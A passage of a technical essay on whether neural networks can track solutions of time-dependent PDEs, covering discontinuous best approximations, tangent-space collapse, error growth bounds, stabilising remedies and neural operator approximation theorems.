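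Suppose the network is a single sine neuron $c\sin(kx+b)$, with $k$ a whole number so that the profile is periodic. The neuron with the smallest root mean square error over the interval equals the larger of the solution's two waves. The $\sin 2x$ wave is larger until $t=\tfrac13\ln2\approx0.23$, when both waves have height 0.79, and the $\sin x$ wave is larger afterwards. The best input weight therefore jumps from 2 to 1 at that time, although the solution changes smoothly.

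A second neuron would remove this particular jump, but no fixed width removes every jump. Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt (1999), in *Approximation by neural networks is not continuous*, proved that for networks with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons, no rule can assign a best network to every target function so that the network changes continuously with the target. The result holds for any $n$, for tanh, Gaussian and step-function neurons among others, and for all $L^p$ norms with $1<p<\infty$, including the mean-square distance. It still holds if the rule only has to cover small targets.

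Their argument is geometric. Suppose that a target $f$ has two different best networks, $N_1$ and $N_2$, equally far away. Move the target in a straight line from $N_1$ to $f$, and then from $f$ to $N_2$. If some other network $N'$ were as close as $N_1$ to a point $y$ on the first stretch, then

$$\|f-N'\|\le\|f-y\|+\|y-N'\|\le\|f-y\|+\|y-N_1\|=\|f-N_1\|.$$

No network is closer to $f$ than $N_1$, so all of these are equalities. In these norms that is possible only if $N'$ lies on the same line as $N_1$ and at the same distance, so $N'=N_1$. The best network is therefore $N_1$ until the target reaches $f$, and $N_2$ after that. If instead every target had exactly one best network, and that network depended continuously on the target, then by a theorem of Vlasov the set of networks would contain the average of any two of its members. The set does not have this property, because the average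 of two networks with $n$ neurons each can need more than $n$ neurons.

This theorem is about functions, but its conclusion also holds for the weights. A small change in the weights makes only a small change in the function, so if the function jumps, the weights must jump as well.

Accepting a nearly best approximation does not always make a continuous rule possible. *Continuity of Approximation by Neural Networks in Lp Spaces* (Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt, 2001) covers networks whose inner weights come from a finite list, as they do on a computer. It shows that for any continuous rule and any constant, however large, there is a target on which the rule's error exceeds the best error by more than that constant. The target can be as large as we like, and the error grows with it, so a continuous rule may still stay within a fixed *factor* of the best. In the heat example, we can keep the frequency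 of the larger wave and set the output weight to the difference between the heights of the two waves. The neuron then fades to 0 as the heights become equal and grows again at the other frequency. The error is always $\sqrt2$ times the best, which at the crossing means 0.79 instead of 0.56.

### The best network may not exist

For some targets there is no best network to follow. Consider two tanh neurons whose biases differ by $h$:

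$$\frac{\tanh(x+h)-\tanh x}{h}.$$

As $h$ shrinks, this approaches the derivative of tanh, $1/\cosh^2x$, with an error of at most $0.39\,h$. With $h=0.01$ the output weights are $\pm100$ and the error is below 0.004. With $h=0.0001$ they are $\pm10{,}000$ and the error is below 0.00004. The error gets as close to 0 as we like but never reaches it, because no finite sum of tanh neurons equals $1/\cosh^2x$. (Near the complex number $z_0=i\pi/2$, tanh grows like $1/(z-z_0)$ and its derivative like $1/(z-z_0)^2$, and adding finitely many terms of the milder kind cannot give the stronger one.)

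Girosi and Poggio (1989), in *Networks and the Best Approximation Property*, used the same construction with the logistic function, of which tanh is a rescaled copy, and expected the result to hold for every nontrivial activation. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2020), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks of fixed size*, found that it fails for ReLU networks with one hidden layer in the largest-difference norm, but extended it to tanh networks of any depth with at least two neurons in the last hidden layer. They also showed that a best network always exists among those whose weights stay below a fixed bound. So if a target has no best network, any sequence of networks whose errors approach the lowest possible value must have weights that grow without limit.

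Requiring the derivatives to be close as well does not rule this out, as Mahan, King and Cloninger (2020) showed in *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* for tanh and derivatives of any order. Their target is $x$, which the neuron $\tanh(hx)/h$ from the previous section approximates together with all its derivatives. No tanh network equals $x$ on an interval. Both functions are analytic, so they would then be equal on the whole line, but the network is bounded there and $x$ is not. Mahan, King and Cloninger also trained a logistic network with 10 hidden neurons to return the first of its two inputs, 100 times from fresh starting weights. The error fell quickly while the weights kept growing at a fairly steady rate.

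A solution can run into such a target partway through. The profile

$$u(x,t)=\frac{\tanh(x+1-t)-\tanh(x-1+t)}{2(1-t)}$$

changes smoothly with time, and at $t=1$ it becomes $1/\cosh^2x$. Two neurons represent it exactly at every other time, with output weights $\pm1/(2(1-t))$. These are 50 at $t=0.99$, 500 at $t=0.999$, and infinite at $t=1$. Accepting a tiny error solves the problem: if we stop the weights at 50 and hold them there until $t=1.01$, the error is at most about 0.00003. Missing best networks are therefore mainly a problem for methods that chase the last digits of accuracy. Limiting the weights does not cure the jumps, though, since in the heat example no weight needs to exceed 2.

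### Similar profiles can have very different weights

Even where a good network exists at every time, fitting a new one at each time will usually not give a continuous path of weights. Swapping two neurons leaves the function unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of all three weights of a tanh neuron. Kainen and colleagues cite a theorem of Sussmann that these are the only ambiguities in tanh networks with one hidden layer, as long as no neuron is redundant. A network of width 10 therefore has $2^{10}\cdot10!$, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings of its weights, so perfect fits at neighbouring times can have very different weights.

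Reordering the neurons fixes that, but a deeper problem remains. Petersen and colleagues proved that a sequence of networks can converge to the zero function while the weights needed to represent them grow without limit, however they are chosen. For example, $\tanh(k^2x)/k$ never exceeds $1/k$ in absolute value, but its slope at 0 is $k$. If the weights of a tanh network of width $m$ are at most $C$ in absolute value, its slope is at most $mC^2$, so a network that represents this function must have a weight of at least $\sqrt{k/m}$ in absolute value. For $k=10{,}000$ and two neurons, that weight must be at least about 71, although the function never exceeds 0.0001.

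### Exact at every time, without a path

Shi and Wang (2026), in *Preserving Conservation Laws in the Time-Evolving Natural Gradient Method*, remark that even if a network can represent the solution exactly at each time, the weights that do so may not form a continuous path. This is consistent with the slicing lemma, because the lemma starts from a space-time network and inherits its width, while here the architecture is fixed in advance and may have no extra neurons.

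One neuron is enough for an example. Let a heat source drive the temperature so that

$$u(x,t)=\begin{cases}(1-t)^3\sin 2x & t\le1,\\ (t-1)^3\sin x & t\ge1.\end{cases}$$

This function has two continuous derivatives in time, and a single sine neuron $c\sin(wx+b)$ matches it exactly at every time. The input weight $w$ must be 2 before $t=1$ (or $-2$, with the other signs adjusted) and 1 afterwards (or $-1$). The weight therefore has to jump at $t=1$, the only time when the neuron's output is zero for every $x$. A network with two sine neurons avoids the jump because one neuron fades out and the other fades in.

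Shi and Wang trace the problem to a matrix $M$. Each entry is the average over all positions of the product of the function's derivatives with respect to two of the weights. When $M$ is singular, some combination of changes in the weights has no immediate effect on the function. In the example, $c=0$ at $t=1$, so only changing $c$ affects the function, and changing $w$ or $b$ does nothing. The tangent space, which is the set of changes in the function that small changes of the weights can produce, has shrunk to multiples of $\sin 2x$, but the solution must next change by a multiple of $\sin x$.

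A singular $M$ can be harmless. If two neurons are identical, moving output weight from one to the other leaves the network's function unchanged, so many weight velocities are equally good and the method may use any of them. Problems arise when the required change lies outside the tangent space, or only just inside it. *Dirac-Frenkel dynamics with inertia for nonlinearly parametrized solutions of evolution problems* (2026) explains that the latter case requires large and unstable weight velocities. The two nearly identical tanh neurons above are an example, since they can produce $1/\cosh^2x$ only with output weights of size $1/h$.

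Lubich and Nick (2025), in *Regularized dynamical parametric approximation of stiff evolution problems*, allow for such cases by not assuming that the functions a network can represent form a smooth surface. That assumption fails in the one-neuron example, where the neurons with $w=1$ fill one plane of functions, those with $w=2$ fill another, and the planes meet only at the zero function. Lubich and Nick point out that the evolving function can still be well determined, up to the size of the remaining residual, when the weights are not.

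### How long the network stays close

The space-time claim fails without its final time $T$. As noted in the first section, a sum of logistic neurons levels off at both ends of the line. Similarly, at a fixed position, a tanh network of any depth tends to some constant $L$ as $t$ grows, because each first-layer neuron tends to a constant and the later layers apply continuous functions to these outputs.

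At any fixed position, the convection solution $\sin(x-\beta t)$ reaches 1 and $-1$ once in every period of length $2\pi/\beta$. The network's errors at those times tend to $|1-L|$ and $|1+L|$, where $L$ is the limit of its output at that position as $t\to\infty$. These sum to at least 2, so one of them is at least 1. The network's largest error over all time is therefore at least 1, however large and well trained it is, and the constant function 0 has a largest error of exactly 1. ReLU networks fail too, because at a fixed position their output is eventually a straight line in $t$, which is either constant or unbounded.

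A network can still approximate the solution up to any finite time $T$, but a larger $T$ may need a larger network. A later section covers how much larger.

A single sine neuron can match the wave at every time, but only if its weights are exactly right. If the neuron's speed is $c$ instead of $\beta$, its largest error at time $t$ is $2|\sin((\beta-c)t/2)|$, which grows until $|\beta-c|\,t=\pi$. With $\beta=30$ and $c=30.01$, the error is 0.01 at $t=1$, 1 at about $t=105$, and 2 at about $t=314$, when the computed wave has a crest wherever the true one has a trough.

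The snapshot claim holds here without a final time. The profiles $\sin(x-\beta t)$ all have derivatives of size at most 1, and Gaby and Ye use a form of the approximation theorem in which a single tanh architecture can approximate, to a given accuracy, every function on a bounded region whose derivatives stay below a given bound.

The path claim survives as well, although slicing alone cannot show it. Let $S(x)$ and $C(x)$ be tanh networks within $\varepsilon$ of $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ on the interval. Since $\sin(x-\beta t)=\cos(\beta t)\sin x-\sin(\beta t)\cos x$, the network

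$$\cos(\beta t)\,S(x)-\sin(\beta t)\,C(x)$$

is within $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ of the solution at every time. Only its output weights move, and they go round smoothly in a cycle without ever growing. So a time-stepped tanh network of fixed size can stay close to the wave for ever, which no space-time tanh network can do.

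## If the weights are moved forward in time, does the network stay close?

A smooth path of good weights often exists, but a time-stepped method does not search for it. At each instant, the method uses only the equation and the current weights to compute how fast the weights should change, then takes a small step. The network stays close to the solution if, at every instant, small weight changes can produce nearly the change the equation requires, and if the equation does not magnify the remaining errors.

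### From the equation to the speed of the weights

Write the equation as $\partial u/\partial t=\mathcal F(u)$, where $\mathcal F(u)$ collects everything except the time derivative. For the convection equation, $\mathcal F(u)=-\beta\,\partial u/\partial x$. The network $u_\theta(x)$ depends on time only through its $p$ weights, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial u_\theta}{\partial t}=\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{\partial u_\theta}{\partial\theta_i}\,\dot\theta_i,$$

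where $\dot\theta_i$ is the speed of the $i$-th weight. Substituting this into the equation leaves the residual

$$r(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{\partial u_\theta}{\partial\theta_i}(x)\,\dot\theta_i-\mathcal F(u_\theta)(x).$$

Automatic differentiation supplies everything in this formula except the $p$ speeds. Finitely many speeds can rarely make $r$ vanish at every $x$, so the method picks the ones that minimize the average of $r^2$ over all positions. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to data, because the speeds enter the residual linearly even though the weights enter the network nonlinearly. Setting the derivative with respect to each speed to zero gives $p$ linear equations,

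$$M\dot\theta=g,\qquad M_{ij}=\Big\langle\frac{\partial u_\theta}{\partial\theta_i}\frac{\partial u_\theta}{\partial\theta_j}\Big\rangle,\qquad g_i=\Big\langle\frac{\partial u_\theta}{\partial\theta_i}\,\mathcal F(u_\theta)\Big\rangle,$$

where angle brackets mean the average over positions and $M$ is the matrix from the previous section. A standard solver for ordinary differential equations then moves the weights. The simplest, Euler's method, adds $\Delta t\,\dot\theta$ at each step. Ordinary training happens only once, at the start, to fit the network to the initial profile.

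*Evolutional Deep Neural Network* (Du and Zaki, 2021) applied this method to deep networks. *Neural Galerkin Schemes with Active Learning for High-Dimensional Evolution Equations* (Bruna, Peherstorfer and Vanden-Eijnden, 2022) derived the same equations. The underlying rule dates from papers of the 1930s. Quantum physicists and chemists call it the Dirac–Frenkel variational principle and use it to evolve approximate wave functions.

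Geometrically, the rule is a projection. The functions $\partial u_\theta/\partial\theta_i$ span the tangent space, and the least-squares problem finds the member of that space closest to $\mathcal F(u_\theta)$. Calling this closest member $P\mathcal F(u_\theta)$, we can write what the network obeys as

$$\frac{\partial u_\theta}{\partial t}=P\,\mathcal F(u_\theta).$$

The distance between $\mathcal F(u_\theta)$ and $P\mathcal F(u_\theta)$ is the projection error.

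In practice the averages are sums over sample points, which brings back quadrature error. Bruna and colleagues focus on this error because it becomes severe in many dimensions. A feature that covers a tenth of the range in each of ten dimensions fills one ten-billionth of the box, so uniformly random points will almost certainly miss it, leaving the weights unchanged. To avoid this, Bruna and colleagues move the sample points along with the solution.

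### The convection equation by hand

For the neuron $\sin(x+b)$, the first section found $db/dt=-\beta$ by matching the two rates of change directly. Least squares gives the same answer. The average of $\cos^2$ over a period is $\tfrac12$, so the equation $M\dot\theta=g$ becomes

$$\tfrac12\,\frac{db}{dt}=-\tfrac12\,\beta,$$

and the residual is exactly zero. The speed is also constant, so Euler's method makes no error either, whatever the step size.

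This is not special to sine. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sequential-in-time training of nonlinear parametrizations for solving time-dependent partial differential equations* that the projection error vanishes for the convection equation whenever the weights include a shift of $x$. A tanh network with one hidden layer has such a shift, because setting $db_j/dt=-\beta w_j$ in every neuron moves the whole profile at speed $\beta$.

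The boundary can still make the solution wrong. Suppose the tanh network matches $\sin x$ only on the interval from $0$ to $2\pi$. As the profile moves right, values from outside the interval enter at the left end. With $\beta=30$, by $t=0.21$ the whole interval is filled with the network's values from between $-2\pi$ and $0$, where it was never fitted. The equation holds at every interior point, but the periodic condition fails.

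Du and Zaki avoid this by giving the network $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs instead of $x$, which makes every function it represents periodic. A neuron is then $\tanh(p\sin x+q\cos x+b)$, and it still follows the convection equation exactly if

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\beta q,\qquad\frac{dq}{dt}=-\beta p.$$

The pair $(p,q)$ now moves in a circle, and the step size starts to matter. Each Euler step moves along a tangent to the circle, which lengthens the pair by the factor $\sqrt{1+\beta^2\Delta t^2}$. With $\beta=30$ and $\Delta t=0.001$, the pair is 57% too long at $t=1$. At the same step size, the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which Du and Zaki also describe, keeps the error below one part in a million.

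### Why a good fit is not enough

Let the network be $c\sin(x+b)$ and start Burgers' equation from $\sin x$. The fit is perfect, with $c=1$ and $b=0$. The equation requires the rate of change

$$-u\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}=-\sin x\cos x=-\tfrac12\sin2x,$$

but the tangent space contains only combinations of $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. The average of $\sin2x$ times either of them is zero, so the best speeds for $c$ and $b$ are both zero. The network remains at $\sin x$ for ever, while the true solution steepens and forms a shock at $t=1$.

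The network must therefore be able to approximate the solution, and its tangent space must be rich enough, throughout the evolution. *Positional Embeddings for Solving PDEs with Evolutional Deep Neural Networks* (2023) lists these requirements separately. The classical universal approximation theorem addresses only the first.

More neurons make a richer tangent space possible but do not guarantee it. Zhang and colleagues consider a sum of $N$ bumps of fixed shape,

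$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,\varphi(x-a_i),$$

with adjustable heights $c_i$ and positions $a_i$. Suppose that at some moment all the bumps have the same height and position. There are $2N$ weights, but changing them produces only combinations of two functions, $\varphi$ and its slope $\varphi'$. Many choices of speeds now have the same effect on the sum, since only the total matters. The usual rule takes the choice with the smallest sum of squares, which gives every bump the same speed. The bumps then move together for ever, and $N$ of them achieve no more than one. Zhang and colleagues call this tangent space collapse.

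The heat equation gives an example in which the network does not stay close to the true solution. Let $\varphi(x)=e^{-x^2/2}$ be the shape of each bump on the whole line, with all the bumps starting at 0 and their heights adding up to 1. The required rate of change is $\varphi''$, and the closest combination of $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ is $-\tfrac12\varphi$, so the heights shrink at rate $\tfrac12$ and the bumps never move. The true solution keeps its total heat, and at $t=2$ it has height 0.45 and is 2.2 times as wide as at the start. The network has height 0.37 and its original width, and has lost 63% of the heat.

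Two bumps at slightly different positions can do much better. Placed at $a$ and $-a$, they imitate the spreading by moving apart with $da/dt\approx1/a$, so $a^2$ grows by $2t$. But at $a=0.01$ that speed is 100, and an Euler step of $\Delta t=0.001$ moves each bump by 0.1, to 0.11 instead of the correct 0.046. Exact collapse is rare, but near-collapse is common in neural networks and requires either tiny steps or damping the speeds.

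### How the projection error grows

Let $w=u_\theta-u$ be the error and $E=\sqrt{\langle w^2\rangle}$ its size. Subtracting the true equation from the network's gives

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial t}=\big[\mathcal F(u_\theta)-\mathcal F(u)\big]+\big[P\mathcal F(u_\theta)-\mathcal F(u_\theta)\big].$$

The first bracket is the equation acting on an error that already exists, and the second is the new error made at this instant. Suppose that the new error has size at most $\varepsilon$, and that for some growth constant $C$ any two functions $v_1$ and $v_2$ satisfy

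$$\big\langle(v_1-v_2)\big(\mathcal F(v_1)-\mathcal F(v_2)\big)\big\rangle\le C\,\big\langle(v_1-v_2)^2\big\rangle.$$

Multiplying the error equation by $w$ and averaging gives $E\,dE/dt\le CE^2+\varepsilon E$, and dividing by $E$ leaves $dE/dt\le CE+\varepsilon$. Multiplying by $e^{-Ct}$ and integrating, a step known as Grönwall's inequality, yields

$$E(t)\le e^{Ct}E(0)+\varepsilon\,\frac{e^{Ct}-1}{C}.$$

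If the network fits the initial condition exactly, with a growth constant of 1 and a projection error of 0.001, the error bound at time 10 is about 22, which is useless for a solution of size 1. An initial fitting error of 0.001 adds another 22 to the bound.

Some problems attain the bound. One example is $\partial u/\partial t=u+0.001\sqrt2\,\sin2x$, starting from 0, with the network $c\sin(x+b)$ and initially $c=0$. The source term has size 0.001 and is orthogonal to the network's tangent space, so the network stays at 0. The true solution is $0.001\,(e^t-1)\sqrt2\,\sin2x$, whose size at time 10 is 22.

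The bound is much smaller for some other equations. For the convection equation with periodic ends, $\langle w\,\partial w/\partial x\rangle=0$, so $C=0$ at any speed $\beta$, and the bound becomes $E(0)+\varepsilon t$, which is 0.01 at time 10. For the heat equation on the interval from $0$ to $\pi$, with both ends held at 0, diffusion damps every error at a rate of at least 1, so $C=-1$ and the error never exceeds 0.001. With periodic ends, diffusion cannot damp an error in the average temperature, so the bound again grows like $\varepsilon t$.

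Zhang and colleagues prove both kinds of bound, with and without diffusion. The bounds are a posteriori, because $\varepsilon$ is the projection error along the path the computation actually took, and we can estimate it only as the computation proceeds. In the Burgers example it is 0.35 from the first instant, which is a clear warning. The theory does not guarantee in advance that $\varepsilon$ will stay small.

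Du and Zaki advertise predictions over indefinitely long times, and the method can run for as long as we like without a larger network, but whether the prediction stays accurate depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$. One of their test problems, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, can be chaotic, so nearby solutions separate exponentially and no numerical method can follow one of them for long. For such cases it makes sense to compare long-run statistics as well as individual trajectories, and Du and Zaki report both.

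If the network's last layer is linear, its solution of the heat equation with the ends held at 0 cannot blow up, even when the tangent space is poor, provided that the time steps are accurate. Scaling the output weights scales the function, so $u_\theta$ itself lies in the tangent space, and the projection leaves $\langle u_\theta\,\mathcal F(u_\theta)\rangle$ unchanged. This average is half the rate of change of $\langle u_\theta^2\rangle$ and is never positive for this equation, so $\langle u_\theta^2\rangle$ cannot grow, though the solution may still be wrong.

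### A universal approximation theorem for the tangent space

Gaby and Ye show that a network with a good enough tangent space exists. Let $\mathcal F$ contain derivatives up to order $k$ and respond in a controlled (Lipschitz) way to changes in $u$. Their Theorem 1 states that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ and every bound $L$ there are a single feed-forward architecture and a bounded set $\Theta$ of weights such that

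- at every $\theta$ in $\Theta$, some choice of speeds makes the residual and its slopes smaller than $\varepsilon$ everywhere in the region;
- for every function whose derivatives up to order $2k+2$ stay below $L$, and whose next derivatives are bounded, some $\theta$ in $\Theta$ gives a network within $\varepsilon$ of it in values and slopes.

For the heat equation, $2k+2=6$. The theorem does not rule out collapse in general. Weight settings such as $N$ identical bumps can still occur, but they lie outside $\Theta$ if every element of the tangent space there is more than $\varepsilon$ from the required rate.

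Theorem 2 turns this into an error bound for equations of the form $\mathcal F(u)=\tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta u+f(x,u,\nabla u)$, with a smooth enough $f$ and solutions that vanish near the edge of the region. There is a second neural network $V$, which takes the weights $\theta$ as input and returns their speeds. If the weights follow $\dot\theta=V(\theta)$ from an initial fit with error $\varepsilon_0$, then

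$$\|u_{\theta(t)}-u(\cdot,t)\|_{H^1}\le\sqrt2\,(\varepsilon_0+2\varepsilon t)\,e^{4Ct}$$

for as long as $\theta(t)$ stays in $\Theta$ or on its edge. The $H^1$ norm measures errors in values and slopes together. (The theorem asks for an initial fit in values only, but the proof needs the slopes as well.)

The bound holds only while the path stays in $\Theta$, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will. The previous section described a smoothly changing profile that two tanh neurons represent exactly with output weights $\pm1/(2(1-t))$, which leave any bounded set before $t=1$. Using a larger network to reduce $\varepsilon$ may also increase $C$, which depends on how sharply the networks in $\Theta$ can bend. Even with $C=1$ and $\varepsilon=\varepsilon_0=0.001$, the bound is 0.23 at $t=1$ and 21 at $t=2$.

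Gaby and Ye also trained such a $V$, which replaces the least-squares problem at every step and works for many initial profiles. An earlier method trained $V$ at randomly drawn weights, most of which no solution reaches. Gaby and Ye's method starts from random weights, follows $V$ forward in time, and minimizes the residual accumulated along the path.

The test was the heat equation in ten dimensions with periodic boundaries, up to $t=0.1$. The network for the solution had 80 tanh neurons and 970 weights, and $V$ was a much larger network with five layers of width 1000. Over 100 random initial profiles, the average relative error at $t=0.1$ was about 60% with the earlier method and 4% with the new one. At $t=0.01$ it was below 2% and below 0.3%, respectively. Training took about 1.3 hours for the earlier method and 15 minutes for the new one, and solving for a new initial profile then took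 under a second on average.

These percentages are ratios of squares. Taking square roots turns 4% into a relative error of 20% and 60% into 77%, while answering 0 everywhere would give an error of 100% on either scale. The test was also favourable in one respect, because the initial profiles were random settings of the 970-weight network and so had no initial fitting error. Gaby and Ye ran a second ten-dimensional test, on a nonlinear wave-like equation, only up to $t=0.15$, the earliest time at which they saw shocks.

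### Remedies and what they cost

The common remedies differ in how they handle directions in weight space that have little or no effect on the function. Identical bumps evolving under the heat equation are a hard test for all of them.

**Regularization** adds a penalty $\mu^2|\dot\theta|^2$ to the average of $r^2$. If moving the weights at unit speed in some direction changes the function at rate $s$, the penalty multiplies the speed in that direction by $s^2/(s^2+\mu^2)$. With $\mu=0.01$, a direction with $s=0.1$ keeps 99% of its speed, one with $s=0.01$ keeps half, and one with $s=0.001$ keeps 1%. Truncation is a cruder version that removes the weak directions (those with small $s$) altogether. Both keep the speeds moderate and still need only one linear solve per step, but the residual is larger whenever following the solution requires moving in a weak direction. Identical bumps stay identical,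 because directions with no effect on the function get speed 0.

**Random sparse updates** change only a randomly chosen part of the weights at each step. With more sample points than weights, a direct least-squares solve takes time proportional to the square of the number of weights, so updating a tenth of them takes about a hundredth of the time. *MAD-NG* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses these updates to avoid the computation, and the possible overfitting, of updating every weight. They can also undo a collapse if the profile drifts as well as spreads. The chosen bumps then have to move enough to make up for the others, which stay fixed, so they separate from the rest and the tangent space grows. If the profile only spreads, the bumps do not separate, because the best speed is 0 for every position, whichever bumps we choose. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the benefit as partial.

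**Refitting** avoids the tangent space in principle. Each step computes the target $u_\theta+\Delta t\,\mathcal F(u_\theta)$ and trains the network to match it. In the error bound of Zhang and colleagues, each step's fitting error replaces the projection error. With $C=0$, fitting errors of 0.00001 over a thousand steps add up to at most 0.01, plus the error of the time-stepping formula. Under the heat equation, one perfect refit with $\Delta t=0.001$ would move two identical bumps from 0 to about $\pm0.045$.

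This approach requires solving a nonlinear training problem at every step, with no guarantee of success. If the bumps start out identical, an optimizer that follows the gradient keeps them identical, so it needs a random push to separate them. A fit that is close in value can also be inadequate when the equation contains second derivatives. If the fit leaves an error of $0.001\sin(1000x)$, the second derivative of that error is as large as 1000, and with $\Delta t=0.001$ the next target is wrong by up to 1. Zhang and colleagues get a sound bound by using the implicit Euler method, which evaluates $\mathcal F$ at the new weights and makes each training problem harder.

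Shi and Wang start from a method of this type, which refits by solving several least-squares problems within each step. Projection errors generally disturb conserved quantities, as when the collapsed bumps lost heat, so after each step Shi and Wang move the weights to the nearest setting with the correct total. For Burgers' equation and a network with 371 weights, this reduced the error in the total from between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ to about $10^{-14}$.

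**Moving only the last layer** keeps the tangent space fixed, so it cannot collapse. *Towards stable and accurate electron dynamics* (2026) does this for neural wave functions of electrons, where moving all the weights is numerically unstable. One cause is that the weights can become complex numbers, for which tanh is no longer bounded. Moving only the last layer let the simulation run longer. But a fixed set of functions describes moving shapes poorly. Hesthaven, Peherstorfer and Unger (2026), in *Nonlinear model reduction for transport-dominated problems*, cite convection and wave problems for which the error with $n$ fixed functions falls no faster than $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the error takes at least four times as many functions. The sine wave is an exception, since $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ suffice at every time.

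**Inertia** is the most recent of these remedies. *Dirac-Frenkel dynamics with inertia for nonlinearly parametrized solutions of evolution problems* treats the speeds $v=\dot\theta$ as quantities with a memory, which obey

$$\tau^2\,\frac{dv}{dt}+(M+\mu^2I)\,v=g.$$

In a direction with strength $s$, the speed approaches its regularized value over a time of about $\tau^2/(s^2+\mu^2)$. Strong directions therefore reach it almost at once, while weak ones keep most of their previous speed instead of dropping towards 0. Each step still requires one regularized least-squares solve, but the penalty now applies to the change from a slightly reduced copy of the last speed. Identical bumps that are already moving apart would continue to separate, but nothing sets them in motion if they start at rest.

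The first experiment used the Allen–Cahn equation, $\partial u/\partial t=0.2\,\partial^2u/\partial x^2+u-u^3$, up to $t=15$, with a periodic network of 1,231 weights. The equation's growth constant is 1, so the factor $e^{Ct}$ in the Grönwall bound reaches about 3.3 million, although in practice errors shrink once the solution settles near $1$ or $-1$. With weak or moderate regularization, the methods with and without inertia were about equally accurate. With strong regularization, the error without inertia grew rapidly, while the method with inertia remained accurate. The same happened when the solver used only a small random summary of the residual, which reduces the computation per step. Too much memory made the results worse because outdated speeds persisted. The amount of memory was chosen to minimize the error against a reference solution, which a user with a new problem would not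 have.

The second experiment followed a probability density in ten dimensions up to $t=2$ with 18,625 weights and 2,000 sample points per step. Without inertia, the errors in the mean and the variances rose sharply after a short time, whereas with inertia they stayed much smaller throughout, on average over five runs. The settings of both methods were tuned using the error in the mean, measured against a simulation of 100,000 particles.

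## Does a network that has learned one time step stay accurate over many?

A network that has learned one time step can stay accurate over any number of steps fixed in advance if its error in a single step is small enough. If the system magnifies small differences, the error allowed per step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, while if the system damps them, the same limit on the error can be enough for any number of steps.

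The methods of the previous section need the equation at every instant. A one-step network instead learns from pairs of states a fixed time $h$ apart, so people can use it even when they don't know the equation.

### One step as a function

An ordinary differential equation describes how a finite list of numbers, the state, changes with time. Let $\Phi$ be the map from the state now to the state a time $h$ later. For a well-behaved equation $\Phi$ is continuous, so the classical theorem, applied to each of its outputs, guarantees that some network matches $\Phi$ to within $\varepsilon$ on any compact set of states. *Data-Driven Learning of Non-Autonomous Systems* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) builds on this with a network that computes the change over the step and adds it to the current state. Because $\Phi$ gives the exact state after time $h$, the only error is in approximating $\Phi$,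 whereas a conventional solver makes an error because its steps are finite.

For partial differential equations, another reason to learn the step instead of the right-hand side $\mathcal F$ is that $\mathcal F$ is unbounded while the step is bounded (Li, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Dissipative Dynamics in Chaotic Systems*). For example, under the heat equation, the function $0.001\sin(1000x)$ has a rate of change of size 1000, but a step of $h=0.001$ multiplies the function by $e^{-1000}$.

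### When the state is a function

The state of a partial differential equation is a whole profile. On a fixed grid the classical theorem still applies, but only to that grid. To cover the profile itself we need a theorem about operators, which are maps from functions to functions. Chen and Chen proved one in 1995, for networks of the form

$$\mathcal G(u)(y)\approx\sum_{k=1}^{p}\beta_k\big(u(x_1),\dots,u(x_m)\big)\,\tau_k(y).$$

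Each $\beta_k$ is a network with one hidden layer that takes as input the values of the input profile at $m$ fixed positions, called sensors, and each $\tau_k$ is a single neuron that takes the output position $y$. If $\mathcal G$ is continuous on a compact set $V$ of continuous functions, and $y$ ranges over a compact region, then for every $\varepsilon>0$ some network of this form is within $\varepsilon$ of $\mathcal G(u)(y)$ for every $u$ in $V$ and every $y$ in the region. The generalized theorem in *Learning in latent spaces improves the predictive accuracy of deep neural operators* (2023) allows deep networks for both parts, an architecture known as DeepONet.

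The step of the convection equation shifts the profile by $s=\beta h$. For profiles $a\sin x+b\cos x$, sensors at $0$ and $\pi/2$ read $b$ and $a$, and

$$\mathcal G(u)(y)=u(\pi/2)\,\sin(y-s)+u(0)\,\cos(y-s).$$

Two sensors and two sine neurons are enough. But these sensors read 0 and 1 from both $\sin x$ and $\sin 5x$, so the network gives the same output for both. Adding sensors only moves the problem to higher frequencies. With $m$ sensors at multiples of $2\pi/m$, the profile $\sin mx$ is 0 at every sensor, so any network gives it the same output as the zero profile. The correct outputs for these two profiles differ by 1 somewhere, so the network is wrong by at least $\tfrac12$ on one of them.

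No network of this kind can therefore handle every profile of height at most 1. Those profiles form a closed and bounded set, but in a space of functions such a set need not be compact. A common bound on the slopes as well as the heights makes it compact, because a profile that oscillates $m$ times with slope at most 1 has a height of about $1/m$, so missing it causes only a small error.

The other common architecture is the Fourier neural operator. Each layer computes the Fourier coefficients of its input, multiplies the low-frequency ones by learned matrices and transforms back. It then adds a bias and a linear function of the input's local values, and applies the activation function. Kovachki, Lanthaler and Mishra (*On universal approximation and error bounds for Fourier Neural Operators*, 2021) proved that such networks approximate any continuous operator between Sobolev spaces, again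 uniformly on a compact set of inputs. They discard the high frequencies, which changes the operator very little on a compact set, and apply the classical theorem to the finite list of remaining coefficients.

Compactness excludes many inputs that people use in practice, such as Gaussian random profiles. Lanthaler, Mishra and Karniadakis (2021), in *Error estimates for DeepOnets*, dropped it, and continuity too, by measuring the squared error on average over a probability distribution of inputs. That matches what training minimizes. But a small average error allows a large error on rare inputs, and repeated application may lead to exactly those. (Limits on learning operators from samples are the subject of a later section.)

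### How errors build up

Let $u_n$ be the true states and $v_n$ the predictions of a network $N$ from the same starting state. Adding and subtracting $\Phi(v_n)$ gives

$$v_{n+1}-u_{n+1}=\big[N(v_n)-\Phi(v_n)\big]+\big[\Phi(v_n)-\Phi(u_n)\big].$$

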